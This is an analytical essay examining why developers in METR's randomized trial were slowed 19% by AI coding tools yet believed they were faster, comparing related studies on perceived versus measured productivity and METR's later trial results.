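Quentin Anthony, a participant who took 38% less time with AI, blamed developers' habits. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) quotes him as saying that developers treat language models "more like a magic bullet" than a tool. Because a model often seems close to a solution, people keep trying for too long. He recommends setting firm time limits, which would cap *c* in the simple model above, and starting new chats often because language models become less reliable as a conversation grows. This is sensible advice, but an estimate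 for one developer is very noisy, and Anthony was guessing about the other fifteen.

Rush guessed that no single factor explains the slowdown. Willison agreed but still singled out one, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects. He had previously favored the learning curve.

### Did the developers do more work, or overuse AI?

Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they had AI, which is the main sign that they took on more work. The researchers told Newman they consider this weak evidence, since line counts vary wildly between tasks, sometimes because a program generates a huge file. They had also looked at many measures, so one was likely to stand out by chance. When they read the work itself, they saw little difference, except perhaps slightly more tests and comments with AI.

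The developers disagreed about whether AI led them to do extra work. One said that he knew how a change should be made, so "the scope is not variable". Another said that without AI he would probably have put less effort into getting some Python tooling right. Extra work may well have lengthened some tasks, but there is no good evidence that it caused most of the slowdown.

Overuse of AI is a harder explanation to dismiss. Newman breaks down the tasks by how developers described their use of AI in the trial: 70 came from those who used it as they normally would, 119 from those who were experimenting, and 57 from those who used it as much as possible. So more than two thirds of the tasks came from developers who said they were not using AI in their normal way.

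According to Newman, AI slowed the normal users less, but it did not speed them up. Overuse could therefore explain a good part of the 19% slowdown, but nothing here suggests that ordinary use would have saved the 20% of time that developers believed they had saved. An estimate from 70 tasks also has nearly twice the standard error of the main result, and the three groups may have differed in other ways.

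### Where these causes would be absent

Most of the supported causes are specific to one kind of work, and the simple model suggests that AI would help more in some other kinds. A new project has no old code to break and few unwritten rules, so AI output should be usable more often (a higher *p*) and need less cleaning up (a lower *k*). In an unfamiliar project or programming language, developers work more slowly by hand (a higher *H*), so AI can save them more time. Better tools also change how much time AI saves, and METR has since run another trial with newer ones.

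Similarly, an AI developer told The Decoder that he found a slowdown plausible in mature projects with many implicit rules, but thought AI could help with new projects, quick prototypes and unfamiliar frameworks. Newman adds that the tools are also better suited to some work inside AI companies, such as coding a small training experiment.

The trial didn't test these predictions, because it included no new projects and no newcomers. The prediction about newcomers is less certain than the one about new projects, because any time newcomers save with AI may come partly from not knowing the code well enough to see what needs fixing.

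## Why did the developers not notice?

If every task takes 19% longer, a 40-hour week contains more than six hours of lost time. Even a loss that large is hard to see in one's own work because programming tasks differ so much in length. These developers had also started out expecting the tools to make them faster.

### How many tasks would it take to notice?

The following calculation is not in the paper by Becker and colleagues, but it uses only their figures. The trial's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.079 for *b*, the effect of AI on the logarithm of task time. Let σ be the standard deviation of log task times that remains once the developers' forecasts have accounted for what they can. With 136 tasks that allowed AI and 110 that did not,

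0.079 ≈ σ·√(1/136 + 1/110)

so σ is about 0.62. Since exp(0.62) is about 1.86, a task that ought to take an hour would often take anything from 32 to 112 minutes, and roughly a third of such tasks would fall outside even that range. AI added about 11 minutes to the hour.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *b* at the usual 5% significance level, one developer needs about

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·σ² ÷ b²

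tasks in each condition. With σ = 0.62 and *b* = 0.174, *n* is about 200. At two hours a task, 400 tasks come to 800 hours, or twenty weeks of full-time work, with a coin flip deciding each time whether to use AI. The participants averaged about 15 tasks in all.

With 15 tasks, the standard error is about 0.32, nearly twice the effect. A developer whom AI slowed by 19% would have less than a one in ten chance of getting a statistically significant result. About three in ten such developers would find that their AI tasks had gone faster. In the trial, 4 of the 16 developers appeared to be faster with AI, which could be due to chance alone. Some may still have been faster, but 15 tasks each are too few to identify which.

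Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes developers compare each task's actual time with its forecast. Forecasts and actual times correlated at about 0.6, so forecasts account for a bit over a third of the variation. A developer who ignored the forecasts and compared only actual times would need roughly 300 tasks in each condition to notice the difference.

Finding evidence against a specific wrong belief is easier. The developers' forecast saving and the trial's measured slowdown are about 0.45 apart on the logarithmic scale. A developer with 30 tasks in each condition would usually detect a difference that large, and one with 15 tasks in all would detect it a little under 30% of the time. So a few of the developers could probably have found good evidence against their own forecasts if they had analyzed their records statistically.

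Noise explains why experience did not correct the developers, but not why they erred in the same direction. If they had judged only by their own noisy results, some would have overestimated AI's effect and others underestimated it, and their average estimate would have been close to the true effect. Something else must have biased their estimates towards a time saving.

The developers also had more evidence than total times. A developer who spends an hour on failed prompts sees that hour pass without a result. Most of the psychological explanations concern how people count, remember or excuse such hours.

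### What they got right

The developers had some general skill at estimating. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks where AI was allowed and 0.59 for tasks where it was not. But a correlation does not show whether all the forecasts are too high or too low by the same proportion. If someone forecasts 30, 60 and 120 minutes for three tasks that take 45, 90 and 180, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every forecast is too low by a third.

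The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks AI would help with more, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast savings of a third or more. They could still be far off overall, just as a scale that shows two thirds of everyone's weight still ranks people correctly.

The two findings are consistent. The average forecast implied a time ratio of 0.76 and the measured ratio was 1.19, so the forecasts had a belief factor of about 0.64. If this factor were the same for every task, AI would save time only where the developer forecast a saving of more than 36% (a ratio below 0.64). In the trial, the slowdown disappeared at roughly that forecast saving.

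The agreement could be partly luck. The most optimistic third of forecasts covers about 80 tasks, and with that few, an estimate of no effect is compatible with anything from a time saving of about a quarter to a slowdown of about 30%. Differences between people may also explain part of the pattern, if the developers whom AI helped most were also the most optimistic, although Becker and colleagues also broke the forecasts down within each developer.

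Ranking tasks by speedup is understandably easier than judging the overall speedup. To rank two tasks, a developer can look for differences between them, such as whether the work is boilerplate or depends on a quirk of the project. Judging the overall speedup requires a baseline, and comparing tasks with each other won't reveal an error that affects them all.

Before they started, the developers were surprisingly accurate at forecasting how long tasks would take without AI. Tasks averaged two hours overall, and those that allowed AI took 34% longer in the raw data, so the averages must have been roughly 135 minutes with AI allowed and 100 without. The developers had forecast 106 minutes for the tasks they ended up doing without AI. For the tasks that allowed AI, they had forecast 87 minutes with AI and 116 without, so these tasks took longer on average than the developers had expected them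 to take without AI.

The developers' own records showed that tasks were taking longer than expected, but overruns are so common in programming that these were easy to explain away. Someone who expects a task to take 87 minutes and finishes after 135 can conclude that AI didn't help, or that the task was harder than it looked and would have taken even longer without AI. Both conclusions fit the recorded time, and someone who already believes that AI saves time has a reason to prefer the second. No one tested whether the developers reasoned this way, but it would explain how they could log their hours accurately and still think AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

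### Did they mistake effort for time?

At least two developers found the work easier with AI, and one of them said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. Another noticed no difference. Developers in the trial also rated the effort of every finished task from 1 (minimal) to 5 (maximum). But when Becker and colleagues discuss effort, they rely on the interviews and on the fact that most developers kept using Cursor.

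They suggest that developers may have traded speed for ease. This is a good explanation for why people kept using a tool that slowed them down, but it doesn't explain why they thought the tool sped them up, since someone who knowingly makes that trade should report a slowdown. Effort can explain the perception gap only if easier work also *seems* quicker, and the evidence for that comes from the psychology of time.

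Block, Hancock and Zakay (2010), in *How cognitive load affects duration judgments*, pooled 117 experiments on how mental load changes people's sense of duration. They found that the answer depends on when people learn that they will have to judge the time:

| | Known in advance (prospective) | Learned afterwards (retrospective) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely basis of the judgement | Attention to passing time | Memory of what happened |
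| Under higher load, the period seems | Shorter | Longer |
| Average effect, in standard deviations | −0.46 | +0.26 |

The usual explanation for the prospective effect is that a demanding task takes attention away from time, so people notice less of it passing. In the experiments that varied difficulty, people judged periods of easy work at 90% of their true length and periods of hard work at 78%. When people judge duration in retrospect, they seem to go by how much they remember changing, and demanding work may leave more changes to remember.

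It's hard to say which column describes the trial. Developers knew they had to log their time, but they gave their overall verdict long afterwards. In the pooled experiments, the prospective effect vanished when people answered after a delay, which suggests that they were relying on memory by then. If the developers also answered from memory, and AI made the work less demanding, AI tasks would seem shorter in retrospect, which is the error they made. But in the memory models that Block and colleagues favour, interruptions make a period seem longer, and an hour of prompting, waiting and reviewing has many interruptions. The theory can therefore predict either result.

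Later experiments support the prospective effect better than the retrospective one. In *The effect of attention and working memory*, people who knew they would have to judge periods of 30 to 90 seconds underestimated them more as a memory task became harder. *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* describes a study that collected both kinds of judgement from the same people and did not reproduce the finding that load affects them in opposite directions.

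Even if the retrospective effect is real, it's probably too small to explain the developers' error. In the pooled experiments, retrospective judgements had a standard deviation of a little under 40% of the average, so an effect of 0.26 standard deviations shifts a judgement by roughly 10%. A developer who remembered a 71-minute task as 48 minutes would be underestimating it by about a third. The experiments also counted anything over a minute as a long duration, and nobody knows how well they apply to two hours of programming.

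The developers had logged their time, so they didn't need to rely on their sense of it. To judge the speedup, they had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI. A developer who watches AI produce 200 lines of code may overestimate the labour of writing them by hand. Laboratory studies of duration don't test for this mistake, because their participants estimate how long something took, not how long something else would have taken.

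### Did they leave out the waiting?

Developers may not have counted the time they spent waiting for the AI. *Physical Time Within Human Time*, a review of how people experience time, uses a waiting room to illustrate the finding that time can seem to pass slowly while people wait, yet they may later underestimate how long they waited.

The trial measured how long developers waited for the AI but not whether they ignored that time, and the waits look too short to explain the misjudgment. Waiting took up about 4% of the time in the labelled recordings, or 3 minutes of a 71-minute task. If a developer forgot that and all the time spent reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, another 9%, the task would seem to have taken about 62 minutes, still longer than the 60 it would have taken by hand. For it to seem like 48 minutes, the developer would have to forget 23 minutes.

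Distraction can't explain why developers misjudged the time they logged, though it could make the true slowdown larger than the measured 19%. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says that he used to lose much of the time AI saved him by opening Facebook or X while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished. He says this happened much less during the study, when he was more conscientious. The instructions also told developers to log only active working time, so any wasted time they left out of the log isn't counted in the 19%.

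### Did they remember the successes better?

Suppose AI saves a developer an hour on one task but adds 15 minutes to each of nine others. The developer loses 75 minutes overall. Saving an hour is memorable, while a 15-minute overrun is well within the usual variation and may not register as a loss. If memory favours striking events, the developer would remember the hour saved and be enthusiastic about AI despite the net loss.

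There is a hint that the losses in the trial were spread out like this. When Becker and colleagues lined up the tasks in each condition from shortest to longest, those that allowed AI took longer at almost every point in the range. A few disasters would have lengthened only the slow end. (This comparison does not correct for the slightly harder tasks on the AI side.)

Quentin Anthony, the participant who blamed developers' habits for the slowdown, gives a reason why successes might stand out. In a statement quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, he calls language models "a big dopamine shortcut button" that may solve a problem in one go, and asks whether people keep pressing it when the chance of success is 1%. This explains why someone keeps prompting better than it explains what they remember afterwards, which the trial did not measure. The developers' comments include failures as well as successes,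 and a wasted hour can also be memorable.

### Did they report what they expected?

The developers forecast a 24% time saving and later reported 20%. The simplest explanation is that they started with a belief and the trial barely changed it. This explanation does not require poor memory or self-deception.

A calculation shows how far expectation alone could go. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that AI saves 24% of the time and is 95% sure that the true saving is between 5% and 39%. The developer then completes 15 tasks, AI adds 19% to their length, and the developer records everything correctly. Bayes' rule combines the old belief with the new evidence in proportion to how precise each one is:

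new estimate = (1 − w)·log 0.76 + w·log 1.19

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the uncertainty in the old belief, about 0.115 on the logarithmic scale, and *s* is the standard error from 15 tasks, about 0.32, so the weight *w* on the evidence is only 0.11. The new estimate is −0.22, a time ratio of 0.80, or a 20% saving in time.

So a developer who reasoned correctly could have given the trial's average answer. The starting range in this example was chosen to produce 20%, and nobody asked the developers how sure they were. But that much confidence is plausible for people who had typically used language models for tens or hundreds of hours. None of those hours came with a comparison, so they could make a developer more confident without making the belief more accurate. The experts who predicted the trial's result were even more optimistic, so the belief was not unique to the participants.

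A similar pattern appears when people judge how *well* they did with AI rather than how fast. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT open beside them. Participants had to consult it at least once per question. Their average answers, out of 20, were:

| | Before | After | Actual score |
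|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with AI | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Own score without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (other people) |
| ChatGPT's score alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

Answering twenty questions did not lower the participants' expectations. Their estimates of their own scores were also close to their estimates of ChatGPT's, and both were too high by a similar amount. This would be expected if they judged their answers mainly by their trust in the tool. They had little else to go by, because nobody told them which answers were right, and their confidence was only a weak guide. When a correct and an incorrect answer from the same person were compared, the correct one had the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

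These participants overestimated their scores by 3.5 points, but they overestimated the benefit of AI by only about 1.4. They thought AI had raised their scores by 4.9 points, and the real gain was about 3.5, judging by the 3,543 people in an earlier study who had answered the same questions without AI. The second error was smaller because they also overestimated how well they would have done without AI. They were right that AI helped, whereas METR's developers thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

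Fernandes and colleagues repeated the study with 452 people, added their own group working without AI, and paid participants for accurate self-assessment. They found the same pattern. People who understood AI better were slightly worse at judging their scores, so expertise doesn't seem to protect against the error. Fernandes and colleagues also cite experiments in which people overestimated the benefit of a sham AI system. These experiments are the most direct support for expectation as an explanation, because a sham system gives no real help that people could misremember.

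Not every study finds that AI makes people overconfident. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, found that every group underestimated its score on a six-question final test, by an average of between half a question and one question. The errors did not differly significantly between those who had used AI and those who had not. But these participants were predicting a test result, whereas METR asked something closer to how much AI had contributed to work the developers had just done.

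Of the four psychological explanations, expectation has the most support. It would push the developers' estimates in the right direction and can produce an error of the right size, and their forecasts measured the belief it starts from. The trial did not show that the forecasts caused the later answers. A rough test would be whether developers who forecast larger speedups also reported larger ones afterward, regardless of their logged times, although 16 people are too few to settle much.

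### Did the question create the gap?

The exit survey relied heavily on memory. Up to about six weeks after their last task, developers had to recall a dozen or more tasks, imagine doing each one under the other condition, and express the overall difference as a single multiple.

The question was confusing because it was about time but the answer had to be a speed. Someone who thought that tasks had taken 1.2 times as long, and missed the examples under the question, might have entered 1.2 and turned a perceived slowdown into a speedup. Someone who thought AI had cut the time to 0.8 of what it was could just as easily have entered 0.8 and turned a perceived speedup into a slowdown.

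Averaging speed multiples can also exaggerate a speedup, if the researchers did this, but it couldn't easily produce the whole effect. For answers centred on "no change" to average 1.25 (a 20% time saving), typical answers would have to range from half speed to double speed.

The conversation around the survey may have mattered more. In the outline for the exit interview, the researcher asks what effect the developer had expected AI to have, and soon afterwards how much it had changed the time. According to the survey form, the survey was the last step of the study. If it came after the interview, some developers had just restated their expectations when they entered their estimate. The outline also includes a review of the developer's logged data, so at least some had probably seen their own times again by then.

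The forecasts are the best evidence that the question did not create the error. Developers estimated each task in units of minutes before any work had started, and their forecasts were too optimistic by 43 percentage points. The later question's delay and awkward scale can't explain that. The question does leave it uncertain how much the developers had learned. Some may have grown doubtful about AI on particular tasks, which a single overall multiple could easily hide. The 20% is decent evidence that they still believed in a speedup, but a poor measure of how large they thought it was.

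### An experiment that would separate the explanations

For a better test, researchers could again assign AI to tasks at random, but measure the time with background recordings so that developers wouldn't have to log it. After each task, the developer would estimate how many minutes it had taken, how many it would have taken under the other condition, and how much effort it had required. Several weeks later, the developer would answer the same questions about the whole set of tasks.

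The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Effort mistaken for time | Developers underestimate the minutes they spent on tasks that felt easy, with or without AI |
| Waiting discounted | The underestimate grows when researchers add random delays to the AI's responses |
| Successes remembered better | Answers are accurate right after each task but too favourable to AI weeks later |
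| Expectation carried over | Telling a random half of developers that AI tends to slow experts down changes their estimates but not their times |
| A wrong idea of the alternative | Developers know how long AI tasks took but overestimate how long they would have taken by hand |
| The form of the question | Developers report a smaller saving in minutes than as a multiple |

Some of these comparisons would need far fewer tasks than the 200 per condition in the earlier calculation. To test whether developers correctly remember how long a task took, researchers can compare each estimate with a recording of the same task, so the huge differences between tasks matter little. It is harder to test developers' estimates of how long a task would have taken the other way, because researchers can compare them only with the average for similar tasks done that way.

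It would also require developers to do some of their work without AI, and METR reports that more of them refused to take part in its next trial for that reason. Researchers could still compare the time developers remember spending with the time recorded, even if those developers never stop using the tools.

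## Do other studies find a gap between felt and measured speed?

Very few studies have measured how AI changed people's working time and also asked the same people how much they thought it had changed. In the best-known example besides METR's trial, programmers who worked much faster with AI underestimated the speedup, which is the opposite of the error in METR's trial.

### The Copilot experiment of 2022

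For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a small HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 to use GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool built on OpenAI's Codex model, and 50 to work without it. The program only had to turn a text request into a text reply and pass 12 automated tests, so the programmers had no existing code to understand and no reviewer to satisfy. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

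In each group, 35 people finished the task and answered a survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the other group's 161 minutes. The Copilot group estimated that the tool had improved their performance by 35%. The other group watched a one-minute demonstration and guessed how much Copilot would have helped them, and their guesses also averaged 35%.

It isn't clear what the 35% is a percentage of, because Peng and colleagues describe the question once as asking how much faster participants had finished and once as asking for a gain in productivity. If people meant 35% less time, their believed time ratio was 0.65 and the true one was 0.44, which gives a belief factor of about 1.5. If they meant 35% more work per hour, which is equivalent to 26% less time, the belief factor is about 1.7. The average estimate was too low on either reading, since the Copilot group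 actually worked at 2.26 times the speed of the others.

But the measurement was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving runs from 21% to 89%, and the participants' estimate of 35% is well inside it. The experiment is good evidence that Copilot saved time on this task, but weak evidence that people underestimated the saving, since their estimate was only about 1.2 standard errors from the measured value, compared with about five in METR's trial.

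The participants probably misjudged the speedup because they underestimated how long the work takes by hand. Someone who took 71 minutes and thought Copilot had saved 35% of the time must have imagined that the task would take about 110 minutes without it, but the real average was 161 minutes. The job advertisement may have encouraged this mistake by putting the maximum expected time at around an hour. METR's developers seem to have made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long the work would take by hand.

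I find no sign in the averages that using Copilot changed what people thought it saved.

The group that had used Copilot for an hour or more gave the same average estimate as the group that had seen a one-minute video. This fits the idea that people report what they expected, which was also the best-supported explanation of the error in METR's trial. Using Copilot did make people value it more, though. Peng and colleagues asked for the highest monthly price at which people would want to hear about its release, and the average was $27 among those who had used it and $17 among the rest.

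The 55% result is now dated, and it was never typical. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls it the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. Every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect, and the largest peer-reviewed field experiment found one about half as large. That experiment measured completed work instead of time, so the comparison is loose. But if Copilot's effect on ordinary work was about half the 55% figure, the same guess of 35% would have been too high.

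### Preferring a tool without working faster

Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, tested the same generation of Copilot on 24 people, 23 of them students. Each participant did one short Python task with Copilot and a different one with Intellisense, an older tool that completes only a single word or symbol. The three tasks were editing a data file, collecting the links from a web page and drawing a chart, with a limit of 20 minutes.

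Participants who finished took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with Intellisense, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). Five people failed to finish with Copilot and two with Intellisense. Three of the Copilot failures began with incorrect generated code that the participant then spent a long time debugging. If each failure counts as the full 20 minutes, both averages are between 11 and 12 minutes.

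Even so, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, and 23 found it more helpful. They rated the helpfulness of its code at 6.16 out of 7, against 4.45 for Intellisense.

This study shows that people can like a tool without a measurable gain in speed, but unlike METR's, it can't show that they misjudged their speed. Participants could prefer Copilot without believing it made them faster, because they liked having a starting point and not having to search the web. Only seven said explicitly that Copilot could save time, and they might have been right. By a rough calculation from the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a time saving of over 40% to a slowdown of over 20%.

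*How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024) describes another experiment that recorded both completion times and self-perceived productivity. The assistants generally reduced completion time and made people feel more productive, so the perceived and measured effects were in the same direction. For experienced participants, however, the assistants could increase completion time. The overall averages don't show whether the people who slowed down also felt more productive.

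### Physicians and their notes

The closest parallel outside programming concerns AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, describes a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% of whom thought they now spent less time on documentation. Their answers had no detectable relationship to the measured changes (odds ratio 0.975, where 1 means no relationship).

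The physicians may still have been right on average. Each increase of 10 percentage points in scribe use was associated with about 30 seconds less documentation per scheduled hour. At that rate, going from never using the scribe to using it half the time would save two and a half minutes an hour. The physicians' answers apparently didn't distinguish those who had saved time from those who hadn't. But nearly all of them gave the same answer, which left only about 34 people for comparison and makes a real relationship hard to detect.

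Lobentanzer says that this study replicated the mismatch in METR's trial. That overstates the result, because METR's developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on average, and this study doesn't show that the physicians made the same mistake.

The table compares these studies with METR's trial:

| Study | Task | Participants | Tools | Believed effect | Measured effect | Error |
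|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues (METR) | Changes to their own open-source projects | 16 experienced developers | Chat and agents, early 2025 | 20% less time | 19% more time | Overrated |
| Peng and colleagues | One small server program | 95 freelancers, 70 of whom finished | Autocomplete, 2022 | 35% less time (26% on the other reading) | 56% less time | Probably underrated |
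| Vaithilingam and colleagues | Short Python tasks | 24 people, nearly all students | Autocomplete, 2022 | No estimate; 19 preferred Copilot | 10% less time, not significant | Unknown |
| Physician study described by Lobentanzer | Medical notes | 252 physicians | AI scribes | 86.5% thought they saved time | Small saving with heavier use | Beliefs unrelated to individual savings |

### When belief and measurement come from different people

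There is far more evidence of a looser kind, in which one group reports how productive it feels and researchers measure another. The trouble with comparing them is easy to write down. Let *B* be a believed change in task time and *M* the true one, for groups 1 and 2. Then

B₁ − M₂ = (B₁ − M₁) + (M₁ − M₂)

Comparing one group's believed speedup with another group's measured result combines any misjudgment with the real difference between the groups, and the data can't separate the two. Suppose developers on new projects correctly believe that AI saves them 30% of their time, while experts on old projects lose 19%. Comparing the first group's belief with the second group's result gives a gap of 49 points, although nobody has made a mistake.

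The groups usually differ in several ways. One may use autocomplete and the other agents, or one may answer a year after the other, when the tools have improved. The quantities being compared often differ too. If 84% of people say they are more productive, we know how many noticed a gain but not how large it was. The percentage would be the same if each of them had saved one minute a week.

Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed study of this kind, *Evolving with AI*. They analysed activity logs from October 2022 to October 2024 from code editors made by JetBrains. The logs covered 400 devices whose owners came to use the company's AI assistant regularly and 400 whose owners never did. Separately, the researchers surveyed 62 developers who used AI.

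| | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users | What surveyed developers said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% felt more productive; 57% spent less time coding |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 | 44% edited their code more often; 50% saw no change |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 | 48% thought their code had improved |
| Switches back to the editor | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% switched context more, 21% less |

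By the end of the two years, the AI users were typing about 14,000 more characters a month than at the start and deleting about 2,400 more. Sergeyuk and colleagues argue that AI has restructured developers' work in ways developers often don't notice.

The logs don't measure speed. More typing could mean more finished work, more rework or a busier job. Users chose to adopt the assistant, and their typing might have grown without it. The "non-users" had only avoided one company's assistant and could have used ChatGPT or Copilot throughout, as most of the survey's respondents did. And 44% of respondents did report more editing, so the change didn't go unnoticed. The study gives good reason to measure behaviour as well as ask about it, but it can't show whether anyone overestimated a time saving.

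### Surveys with no measurement at all

Several studies published in 2026 did not measure productivity objectively, but they still show what people believe. Their findings vary surprisingly widely.

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Both times, 84% said that AI had made them more productive, and 77% gave the same rating in both surveys. Nobody moved to a negative rating. Meanwhile, the share who said that AI had worsened at least one aspect of their experience, such as concentration or mental effort, rose from 14% to 27%. Changes in experience did not correlate with changes in perceived productivity.

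The ratings may have stayed stable because the benefit was stable and people perceived it correctly, or because people formed an opinion early and kept it. Most of the engineers had changed their combination of tools between ratings, which makes the stability a little suspicious, but only measuring the benefit could show which explanation is right.

In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) collected 2,989 survey responses about Copilot at the bank BNY Mellon. Of the developers, 86% were satisfied with it, but around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week, which is under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Satisfaction and estimated savings correlated only weakly (r = 0.34), and nearly 400 people were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than about half an hour. The researchers considered using objective data, such as how often developers accepted Copilot's suggestions,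 but couldn't get it reliably for everyone.

This shows that developers do not always claim enormous benefits. It also supports a cautious reading of the student experiment, since these developers distinguished between liking a tool and saving time with it.

Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, got very different answers from 57 people at a technology company in May 2025. A productivity gain was perceived by 88%; 44 people put it at 25% or more, and twelve gave no figure. With a 25% gain, the same work takes 20% less time, which would save eight hours in a 40-hour week if it applied to all of someone's work. Most people at the bank reported saving less than one hour a week.

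Some of this difference is probably real, because the companies used different tools for different work. But the two questions also tend to draw different answers. People asked for hours per week have to consider how much of the week they spend coding, while people asked for a percentage can think of the tasks where AI helped most. Neither survey can show which group's estimates were more accurate.

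*AI Tools in Software Development* (2026) reports that people who felt more productive with AI also tended to think their code was better. Both measures are opinions, so general enthusiasm for AI could produce this correlation even if neither speed nor quality had changed.

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) summarises an earlier study of students and professionals that may help explain such beliefs. Of the usage measures in that study, the share of Copilot's suggestions that people accepted was most closely related to perceived productivity. This makes sense if people judge a tool by how often it gives them something usable. But the acceptance rate leaves out the time spent reading and fixing suggestions, and how quickly the developer would have worked alone.

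### A systematic review of perceived and objective results

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants. To compare outcomes, they used the 27 that explicitly studied productivity, which contained 167 usable findings. They classed each finding as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and recorded whether it was based on people's perceptions or on an objective measure.

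Wittig and colleagues classified each finding according to how the original paper reported it. If the paper gave a statistical test, they went by whether the result was significant. If it gave the proportions of people who gave each answer, they used the most common answer, or called the finding mixed if the top two were within five percentage points. If the paper only described a tendency, they accepted the stated direction.

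The table divides the same 167 findings in two ways:

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By what the finding rests on** | | | | | |
| Perceptions | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% | 90 |
| Objective measures | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% | 77 |
| **By how the paper reported it** | | | | | |
| Stated tendency | 81% | 6% | 13% | 0% | 54 |
| Proportions of answers | 57% | 30% | 0% | 14% | 37 |
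| Statistical test | 54% | 32% | 13% | 1% | 76 |

Perceived results were more often positive than objective ones, which would fit a tendency to overrate AI. But part of the difference may come from the rules for classifying results. A small experiment in which AI users were somewhat faster counts as neutral if the difference isn't statistically significant, while a survey can count as positive without any significance test. Under these rules, the students' completion times with Copilot would count as neutral and their preference for it as positive, although neither result shows that they misjudged anything.

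Survey wording can also hide negative results. Wittig and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed either no change or a loss. None of the 37 findings based on proportions was negative, perhaps partly because of such questions.

The difference between perceived and objective findings was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the test treated the findings as independent even though each paper contributed about six on average. A rough calculation suggests that the difference would no longer be significant if this dependence halved the effective number of findings. Wittig and colleagues therefore call their tests exploratory.

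The review also found benefits beyond developers' perceptions. Over half of the objective findings were positive, as were almost all findings about time, except for the time it took to review or accept pull requests. Developers were willing to criticise the tools, as five of the eight findings about the tools themselves, mostly about their accuracy, were negative. Because the review counts only the direction of each finding, not its size, it can't detect the most ordinary kind of overrating, in which a tool saves 10% and people think it saves 30%.

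### When do people overrate AI, and when do they underrate it?

The 2022 freelancers estimated a somewhat larger speedup than METR's developers did. Their estimate was still too low, while the METR developers' was too high, because the measured effects differed much more than the estimates.

If people tend to guess that AI saves between a fifth and two fifths of their time, they will underrate it where it saves more and overrate it where it saves less. They would be most likely to underrate it when writing short, self-contained programs from scratch. This would be especially true of less experienced programmers, who benefited more in the Copilot experiment. Experts working on large projects they know well would be most likely to overrate it.

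Lobentanzer similarly attributes the contrast between the two experiments to the complexity of the tasks. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the tools, the year, the participants' experience, how they were paid and when they gave their estimates. Two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered. The study by Fernandes and colleagues is also an exception to the pattern. Its participants benefited substantially from ChatGPT on logic questions and still overrated the benefit, though they were judging their scores, not their speed.

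A better test would have the same developers do both kinds of task, with and without the same tool, and give an estimate after each one. Repeating it over months would show whether their estimates improve with experience. According to Vella and Blincoe, studies that combine long-term activity data with a developer survey have so far run the survey only once.

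## Do developers still misjudge newer tools?

The 19% slowdown was among developers using AI tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial to see how the effect was changing. The results suggest that AI was saving developers some time by late 2025, although METR considers the data unreliable. The trial provides much less evidence on whether developers judge the saving correctly.

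### The second trial

Ten of the original developers came back, and METR recruited another 47. The group had a median of 10 years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits' projects were more varied than the original ones, and some were smaller, newer and less mature. As before, METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task. Many now used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR paid the developers $50 an hour, a third of the original rate.

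METR (2026) published these results in February:

| | Change in task time | Confidence interval | A 60-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 min |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 min |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 min |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. METR's post calls the result for returning developers "a speedup of -18%". The figure must be a change in task time, because the accompanying text describes AI as speeding these developers up, whereas a negative speedup would literally be a slowdown.

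Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned about posts claiming that new METR research showed an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten developers, and its confidence interval runs from a large time saving to a 9% slowdown. The estimate for the other 47 developers is close to zero.

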